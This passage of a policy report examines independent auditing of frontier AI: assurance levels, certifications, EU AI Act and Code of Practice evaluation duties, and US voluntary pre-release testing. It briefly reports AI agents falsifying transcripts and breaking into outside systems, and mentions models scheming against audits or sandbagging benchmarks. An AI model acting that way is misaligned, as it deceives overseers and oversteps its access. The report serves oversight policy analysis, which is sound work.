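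In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The combination is sensible because an agent can make mistakes even when a company has good controls, and good test results don't show that the company protects its customers' data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the offering promising but warns that the assessors must also prove their expertise and independence. Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells such assessments, so stricter rules for assessors could benefit her business.

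### What frontier developers hold

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman had certified its AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic and OpenAI offer SOC 2 reports to business customers. Customers usually have to agree to keep a report confidential before reading it, so the public rarely learns what the auditor found.

AIUC-1 is mainly for companies that build products on top of AI models. KPMG, which has a certificate for one of its own agents, names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. None of these is a major frontier developer.

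None of the three credentials shows whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to auditors, holds all three, so its customers have some evidence that it manages AI systematically, protects data and tests its agents against attack. But they still depend on whoever trained the underlying model, and Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

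### The four assurance levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) is a grade for an audit, not for a company's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they have to take on trust.

| Level | Scope | Access | Duration | Taken on trust | Deception it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
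| AAL-1, limited | One AI system | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Almost none |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems, and company practices | Part of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, safety cases and staff interviews | Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Cherry-picked test results, but not sophisticated fraud |
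| AAL-3, high | The whole company | All model internals, computing records, and any system, decision or relevant employee | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company, including its hardware | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Continuous | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

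Auditors can also state stronger conclusions at higher levels. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-3, an auditor could state that the company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. The auditor can say this only because they can account for nearly all of the company's computing.

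Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level of practice at the time and count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. One possible definition of a leading developer is a company that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best.

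The proposal for AI Assurance Levels (AALs) projected that AAL-2 would become practical by mid-2026, given some investment. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The proposal described both 2027 dates as uncertain.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that its model weights are protected from theft. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The auditor first has to settle which copies and which attackers the claim covers. Suppose it covers every copy of the developer's best model and every attacker except foreign intelligence services.

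In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor reads the security policy and receives a signed list of the people who can access the model's weights. Querying the model helps little because it does not show who can copy the weights. The auditor might notice that the policy omits backup copies, but would have to accept the list as accurate.

For AAL-2, the auditor compares the list with a sample of actual access records, interviews security engineers, reads reports of past incidents and hires specialists to try to break in. These checks could reveal that former employees still have working accounts. If the specialists get in, the claim is false, but if they fail, a better attacker might still succeed. The auditor could also miss a forgotten copy on computers outside the sample, and a company determined to hide an earlier theft probably could.

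At AAL-3, the auditor can examine every site that holds the weights, including a customer's data centre with a special version of the model. Automated monitoring reports new copies and unusual transfers. If the company moves the weights, the finding lapses until the auditor has checked the new site. The auditor still relies on the monitoring equipment, so someone who tampered with it could get past the checks.

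An AAL-4 audit allows for the possibility that the company is lying. Several teams that share no tools or software make unannounced visits, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report a theft. They could still miss a completely new method of attack.

A higher level does not broaden the claim being audited, so even an AAL-4 finding would not show that the weights were safe from the intelligence services the claim excluded. Copying the weights also leaves the original intact, so auditors who arrive after a theft may find nothing missing.

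### Treaty-grade checks

AAL-4 is for parties that have strong reasons to distrust each other. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an agreement between the United States and China on basic AI safety standards. Such an agreement would face a problem that arms-control negotiators have long faced: each government would want proof that the other's developers were following the rules, but would worry that foreign inspectors might steal its own developers' secrets.

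One partial solution is to account for computing power. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, which can provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify the use of 70 million, any secret training run there used at most 2 million. That might be enough for a small model but not for a frontier one. The method works only if inspectors know about all the data centres and can trust the records, which is why AAL-4 also includes hardware checks.

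Cryptography could give inspectors more reliable results while revealing less confidential information to them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. A developer could in principle use one to prove that it was still running the model the auditors had approved, but current methods need too much computing power for frontier models. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried a related technique that hides the model from the evaluators and the test questions from the company. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

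The AI itself may also deceive auditors. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being capable of very sophisticated scheming against an audit. By July, agents in the Hugging Face incident were already falsifying transcripts in small, easily spotted ways. If models get better at this, auditors at every level will need records that the model cannot alter, including at AAL-1 and AAL-2, where auditors are least able to check what they see.

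### Rules for companies and auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the whole company instead of individual models. Brundage also argued for this in his *Scaling Laws* interview with Rozenshtein (2026). An auditor can be right about a public chatbot and still miss a more dangerous model that only employees use. The Hugging Face incident supports this argument because most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model.

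An audit of one system can mislead in other ways. The company may change the model's tools or filters after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company with a well-protected public product may also leave its training computers exposed.

The auditors would check each part of the company as often as it changes. They might review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor deployed models for changes in behavior. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the company would warn the auditor before changing them.

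Lead auditors would not be allowed to own shares in a company they audit. Subcontractors would be, if they disclosed the shares, because many AI experts hold shares in frontier developers and excluding them all would leave too few people. Some of these companies are private, so former employees can't easily sell their shares. The compromise is reasonable for narrow technical tasks, but a shareholder should not be the only person who checks a critical result.

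Auditors would also avoid depending on one client for too much of their income. Other fields usually limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees, which may be unrealistic when there are so few frontier developers.

Payment is the least settled part of the proposal. Someone other than the developer must pay an auditor at AAL-3, but developers could still pay at the lower levels. Other possible sources of money include insurers, industry levies, large customers in regulated industries, and funds run by regulators. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on this by the end of 2026. In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a body to provide accreditation and funding, and complained that safety claims still depended on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies had selected.

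### An auditor of auditors

Someone would also have to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit, modelled on the PCAOB, that would write standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures with fines or the loss of accreditation. One way to inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

The government would give final approval to the standards. The body could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, to prevent any one government or industry from controlling the body. Shared control could make the standards more acceptable abroad, but it could also slow decisions in a field where methods go out of date within months.

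Until such a body exists, nobody can stop an auditor from labelling shallow work AAL-2. Desai found the same gap in the White House accord, which calls for outside assessments but does not define who is qualified to do them or what independence means.

The proposed levels compare with today's certificates as follows.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 with AIUC-1 | AAL-2 | AAL-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
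| Who picks the auditor? | The company | The company | The company, under standard terms | Not settled |
| Who pays? | The company | The company | Possibly the company | Someone else |
| Against what standard? | Rules for managing AI | AICPA criteria and AIUC's tests | The company's claims and policies, the law and industry practice | The same as AAL-2 |
| With what access? | Documents and staff | Records of controls, and the agent | Samples of internal records, staff and part of the model's internals | Anything in the company |
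| Who sees the result? | The public sees the certificate | Customers see the report, and the public sees the certificate | The board gets the full report and the public a summary | The same, plus an overseer |
| Who can act on it? | The certifier and customers | AIUC and customers | The company and customers | The same, plus a regulator if the law allows |

### Cost and the shortage of auditors

Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. Leading developers could easily afford any of these.

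The estimate for AAL-4 looks too low. Fifteen specialists at $300,000 a year each would use up $4.5 million. That might pay for one permanent team, but AAL-4 needs several independent teams, as well as hardware tests and secure equipment.

A shortage of people limits auditing more than a shortage of money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. If an AAL-2 audit takes eight people four months, ten audits a year would need about 27 full-time staff, which seems manageable. Permanent AAL-3 teams of 15 at ten developers would need 150 people, a large share of the field.

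Brundage suggests forming "dream teams" of accountants, security testers, AI safety researchers and academics, according to Kahn (2026) in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. Universities are a promising source because many researchers have the technical skills and could use the extra income. But a team drawn from several organisations needs one lead auditor who is responsible for the whole result, or each specialist may assume someone else checked the gaps between their areas.

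Fear of lawsuits could shrink the supply further. A small auditor could lose far more in court than it earned from an audit, so it might refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which most need checking. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. This protection should not cover negligence, or victims might be unable to recover losses from anyone.

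Desai warns that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some startups might give up on launching a product. Limiting the requirement to frontier developers would exempt most small companies.

### The risk of box-ticking

Suppose an auditor's checklist requires a company to check every 90 days who has access to its model weights. A manager could approve every name without reading the list, and the company would still pass.

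Brundage and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the goals of an audit fixed while letting auditors choose and change their methods. In this case, an auditor could ask why each person needs access, or try to log in with a former employee's account. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the missing evidence was unfavourable.

Because of this flexibility, two auditors may examine different things, and a company can look for the more lenient one. An overseer could limit this by comparing audits of similar companies. Regulators also need to keep up with the technology. Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date.

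Weak audits could be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. That could happen if a court treated a shallow audit as proof that a company had been careful. Brundage and colleagues also oppose giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors.

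Developers also need a reason to accept a demanding audit when cheaper certificates are available. Customers, investors and insurers could insist on the demanding audit, but a company that keeps its best models for internal use has fewer customers to satisfy. Governments could require audits before buying AI for health care or defence. That would help build the market for audits, though it would not affect developers that don't sell to governments.

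### Who funds AVERI

The main sponsor of the assurance levels is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank led by Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. When it launched in January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, and current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies.

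In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage states that no donor provides most of AVERI's money. He also discloses that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered free use of their models. Such access could save an auditor a lot of money, so it deserves the same scrutiny as a cash gift.

AIUC is the most awkward funder because it sells certification and insurance, and two of its staff, including co-founder Rajiv Dattani, co-wrote the paper. The paper describes insurers as "natural principals for auditing services", which suits AIUC's business, though it concedes that insurance is a poor fit for the most uncertain risks.

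AIUC's funding of AVERI doesn't show that the proposal is wrong. AVERI has disclosed its funders, and the levels would expose the limits of AIUC's own product, which tests one agent rather than auditing a whole company. The conflict of interest would be more serious if AVERI began to rate auditors. Brundage expects AVERI to use informal pressure to do some of the kind of work the PCAOB does, which could mean judging audits that a donor sells or accredits. AVERI could avoid this by leaving those ratings to others or by no longer taking AIUC's money.

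### Pilots by late 2026

AVERI does not want to become a large auditing firm, but at its launch it planned pilot audits to show that the approach can work. It does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

Other evaluators' work has met parts of the AAL-2 description. METR's embedded assessment at Anthropic and the Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI both gave outsiders a great deal of internal evidence, but neither project covered enough of the company or lasted long enough to meet all of it.

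The embedded assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to this autumn could come closer to AAL-2. Charnock and colleagues want them to cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and whether models behave as intended. That would be a good start, but AAL-2 also calls for auditors to repeat some of the company's tests and check that the models they examine are the ones in use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how the new access can produce useful results. At a minimum, each report should state what the evaluators saw, which tests they repeated and what they accepted without checking, so that readers can judge the assurance level.

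## External assessment under the EU AI Act

Developers can refuse nearly all the outside checks of frontier models described so far. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, makes some checks compulsory. It applies to any company that puts AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever it is based (amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

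The Act has two largely separate sets of rules. One covers AI systems with high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, and sometimes requires a certificate from an outside body. The other covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Nobody certifies these models before release, but a regulator can demand access to them.

### High-risk uses and notified bodies

The high-risk category covers specific uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, credit and policing. It also covers AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, a company must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

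| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The company itself |
| Biometrics, if the company fully applies standards recognised by the EU | The company itself or a notified body, as the company prefers |
| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A notified body is a certifier that a national government has approved to carry out assessments under EU law. One such body missed the PIP breast implant fraud. The company being assessed chooses and pays the notified body, which examines the company's quality management and technical documents and runs its own tests if the company's are not good enough. The notified body can also get access to the trained model, but only after trying other reasonable ways to check the system.

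To become a notified body, a certifier applies to an authority in its country. According to Recital 126 of the Act, it must show that it is competent, independent and free of conflicts of interest, and that it has suitable cybersecurity. The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states.

These rules do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to listed uses in August 2026 and to regulated products in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. The rules will now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

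Even the new dates may be hard to meet. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted only nine member states with both required authorities, one to approve certifiers and one to police the market. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that approvals of certifiers under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to approve them and then assess all the devices.

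The 2026 amendments let existing notified bodies for regulated products assess AI in those products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. This period ends in January 2028, about six months before the product rules apply, so any body that still lacks approval under the AI Act may have to stop these assessments just as demand for them rises.

### Duties for the most capable models

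The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from attackers, and report serious incidents. The Act does not explicitly require an outside evaluator for any of these duties.

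That requirement comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and independent experts led the drafting. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text, with a statement from the experts who chaired the drafting.

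Companies that sign the chapter promise to write a safety framework, assess each model's risks before release, and report the results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

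Under the Code, developers must have qualified outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. An evaluator must not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. The developer still picks the evaluator, and the Code does not specify who pays. An ordinary fee is probably acceptable, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would presumably not count as independent.

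Evaluators are entitled to "adequate" access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning, and a version with as few safeguards as possible. They should also get relevant information about training data and earlier tests, and enough computing power and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is more than outside evaluators have usually had. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without permission.

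The Code has two exceptions to the requirement. The similar-model exception applies if a model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a "safe reference model". The developer must meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher on benchmarks of general capabilities or of capabilities specific to that risk, apart from minor differences that do not materially increase the risk.
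- It knows of no other difference that would make the new model materially more dangerous.

The developer must know the reference model in detail, so it can't use a rival's closed model as the reference. This exception makes sense for a cheaper, weaker version of a model that outsiders have already tested. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can also serve as a reference, even if no outsider had ever evaluated it, so a developer could skip outside evaluation of a new model that resembles it.

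The comparison also relies heavily on benchmarks, and *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) questions whether these can show compliance with the Code. A model that deliberately did badly on benchmarks could look no more capable than its predecessor. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement errors, but a developer that doesn't suspect deception may set it too low.

The no-evaluator exception applies if a developer searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but cannot appoint one. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but does not have to delay the release.

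Outside testing continues after release. Unless the similar-model exception applies, developers must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. This gives evaluators much more freedom than a contract that requires the developer's approval to publish.

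The Code requires much less outside scrutiny of the company itself. Developers check at least once a year whether they have followed their own safety frameworks, but need outside assurance on this only "as appropriate".

### Who signed

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to the European Commission. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, objecting that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

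Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice must still obey the Act, but they have to show in some other way that they do. Because the rule on outside evaluators is in the Code and not the Act, Meta, which hasn't signed, could argue that thorough internal testing is enough.

### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million.

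The AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the normal interface or by deeper technical means, including source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an investigation by issuing a formal alert.

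An expert appointed by the AI Office has a much stronger position than an evaluator hired under the Code, because the developer did not choose the expert and risks a fine if it refuses access. The Commission can also act on the findings. In September 2026 its spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

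### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The questions covered safety, copyright and transparency. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

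In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the AI Office's requests covered "external evaluation", among other subjects. As of early December, the AI Office does not appear to have fined any developer or announced a formal evaluation of a model.

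*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, while most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased model.

There are also good arguments that the Act applies. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes a passage of the Act that covers systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release or use. Some of the agents were also copies of a publicly available model. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act. However, the Code does not treat an incident report as an admission of wrongdoing. If the narrow reading prevails, the AI Office will have little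 power over models that a company uses only internally.

### One model's route to the market

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code plans to release its best model yet in March 2027.

1. **During training**, the developer realises that the model will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it later sends the AI Office its safety framework. No outsider has tested the model yet.
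2. **Before release**, the developer's own tests show that the model is no better than its predecessor at persuasion but clearly more capable in general. The higher general scores rule out the similar-model exception, even for manipulation, so the developer looks for evaluators for all four risks. A biosecurity group, a cybersecurity firm and a team of persuasion researchers each get 20 business days with the model. Nobody qualified offers to test for loss of control, so the developer relies on its own tests for that risk and allows a wider safety margin.
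3. **At release**, the developer decides that the risks are acceptable. It owes the AI Office an unredacted report, including any available reports from the outside evaluators and its reasons for not using one for loss of control. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the release. If it believes that the developer is acting in good faith, it may accept an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.
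4. **After release**, more independent evaluators test the model. The AI Office reads the developer's report, which must include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more. If it is still not satisfied, it can appoint its own experts, and the Commission can order restrictions.
5. **From December 2027**, a company that sells a hiring tool built on the model must assess the tool itself. A company that uses the model for facial recognition needs a notified body unless it can fully apply recognised standards. Neither assessment repeats the tests for weapons or cyberattacks.

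The developer followed the Code, but no outsider tested the model for loss of control before release. The AI Office might not learn the full reasons until three weeks after the public got access.

The table applies this report's six questions to the three kinds of outside check.

| Question | Notified body | Evaluator under the Code | AI Office evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The company | The developer | The AI Office |
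| Who pays? | The company | Not stated | The EU |
| Against what standard? | The Act's rules for high-risk systems | The Code's rules for testing and the developer's own risk limits | The Act, with the Code as a guide for signatories |
| With what access? | Documents, and the model if necessary | "Adequate" access to the model and related information | Documents, the model and source code |
| Who sees the result? | The company and the authorities | The developer, the AI Office, and the public if the evaluator publishes | The AI Office and the developer |
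| Who can act on it? | The notified body, by refusing a certificate, and national authorities | The developer and the Commission | The Commission |

### Criticism from both sides

People who think the Code is too weak can point to its first draft. The Decoder reported that it would have had developers ensure independent testing by bodies such as the AI Office and suitable third parties before release. The final version gives the AI Office no regular role in testing before release and allows developers the two exceptions.

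The similar-model exception is the easier one to defend. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes it as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on the frontier. The world has only a few hundred specialists, and testing every minor release would waste their time. The exception would be safer if it applied only when the reference model had been externally evaluated.

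The exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator is more open to abuse, because the developer sets the terms of the job and judges who is qualified. A developer that offered a low fee and poor access might attract nobody and so qualify for the exception. Without it, though, a real shortage of evaluators could block releases for reasons unrelated to safety. The AI Office could reduce abuse by publishing a list of evaluators it considers qualified and asking any who turned down a job why they did so.

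AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code gives developers a powerful incentive to adopt safer practices. That incentive depends on whether developers expect the AI Office to notice violations. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people, while *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new enforcement team at 38. Either figure is only about one person per company that received a request in August. The experts who chaired the Code's drafting wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The 2026 amendments call for adequate staff but set no number.

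The complaint that the Act is too burdensome is strongest for high-risk uses. The EU conceded in the 2026 amendments that late standards had made compliance harder than expected. For biometrics, the lack of standards also forces companies to use notified bodies, which are scarce. Both problems arose because governments and standards bodies did not prepare in time. The EU responded by postponing the rules, which is fair to companies but makes people rejected by hiring software wait another 16 months for the Act's protections.

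The burden could also grow for developers of general-purpose models. The chairs assumed the Safety and Security chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But as computing gets cheaper, hundreds of models could pass the fixed threshold within a few years, including many far from the frontier. The chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold and to give developers a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

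*Global AI Governance Overview* objects instead that the Code requires measurable risk levels but gives too little practical guidance on how to turn them into a working system. Vague rules can lead a cautious developer to do more than necessary and let a careless one do very little. The chairs suggested reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in exceptional cases. Since a test can become useless within months, the AI Office will probably have to supply most of the missing detail through guidance between reviews.

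## The White House accord and voluntary government testing

American federal officials have so far relied on developers' consent for access to frontier models, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand it. In 2026 President Donald Trump's administration created two voluntary schemes. An executive order of 2 June allows government staff to test the most capable models before release. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, six companies promised to hire outside auditors. The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

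### Government testing before release

The government already had a testing programme run by CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, mostly for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CGTN (2026) reports that these build on agreements from Joe Biden's presidency, which Trump's officials renegotiated.

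Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI is not independent of industry, noting that it describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. CAISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it has no contract to protect. But like METR, it needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, and it may be reluctant to embarrass companies because its job includes helping them.

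The June order created a separate process in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, has the main say. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at advanced cyber tasks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
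2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose partners who get the model early.

The last step gives defenders a head start. If a new model is very good at finding software weaknesses, an electricity company with early access can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool.

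The order sets no pass mark and rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, so officials who find something alarming can only share their assessment and try to persuade the developer to wait. Because the benchmarks measure only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify under the order, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

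The order requires only that officials consult the Commerce Secretary, through CAISI's parent institute, and does not name CAISI itself. The consultation requirement was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also reports that a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days of government access and that some industry officials wanted 14.

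Thirty days is slightly longer than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most outside evaluations. But it is a maximum, and it is unclear when the period starts. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the period ends with release to trusted partners, not to the public, and that the order doesn't define "trusted partners".

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to five banks on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. If the banks are trusted partners, the government could start testing on 2 May, two months before the public launch. If the developer calls the banks ordinary early customers, it could argue that the 30 days need not start until June.

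Jones Walker also argues that the developers most likely to volunteer already test their own models, so the government would mostly duplicate their work. This is only partly right, because the NSA knows things about foreign hackers and their targets that no company does, and may therefore recognise a dangerous ability that a developer's tests miss.

### The framework that officials kept private

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. On 4 August they presented the framework at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported the same day that the White House would not publish it.

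What outsiders know comes mainly from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes the main points:

- The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it clearly defines neither term.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to launch as possible.
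- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
- The models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the company's employees have limited access to them.
- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be left out.

Testing a nearly finished model makes the results more representative of the model that is released. METR's 2023 tests of GPT-4, for instance, used a weaker version than the one OpenAI released. But late testing leaves little time to fix problems, and it misses harm that occurs during training or internal use, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face. The limit on employees' access might reduce internal risks during the review, though staff could have used the model for months by then.

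Officials can download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, so the gap for these models is less serious for testing than it looks. However, they can do this only once everyone else can download the model too. Nolan notes that the strongest open-weight models from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are among those that worry Washington most.

Smaller laboratories object that customers may come to prefer models that look "government-approved", which would put companies that can't take part in the review at a disadvantage. Only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, so the others also can't tell whether their next model would qualify.

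Twenty-eight advocacy groups from across the political spectrum, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operating details. Their letter, published by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), made the request partly because Congress was working on AI legislation. The groups accepted that officials might have to withhold some parts for security reasons. The libertarian Cato Institute had made a similar complaint about secrecy in Londoño's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026).

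Other critics drew different conclusions from the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also signed the letter, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The order gives officials no power to block a release, so Thierer must be worried about informal pressure, which outsiders can't rule out without seeing the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

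It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train their models on published questions, and the questions might give attackers ideas. These reasons don't apply to procedural rules, such as which officials take part or how long a review can last. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls for a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model by default. That would protect companies from open-ended delay, though officials who found a serious danger near the deadline would need some way to ask for more time.

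### What the six companies signed

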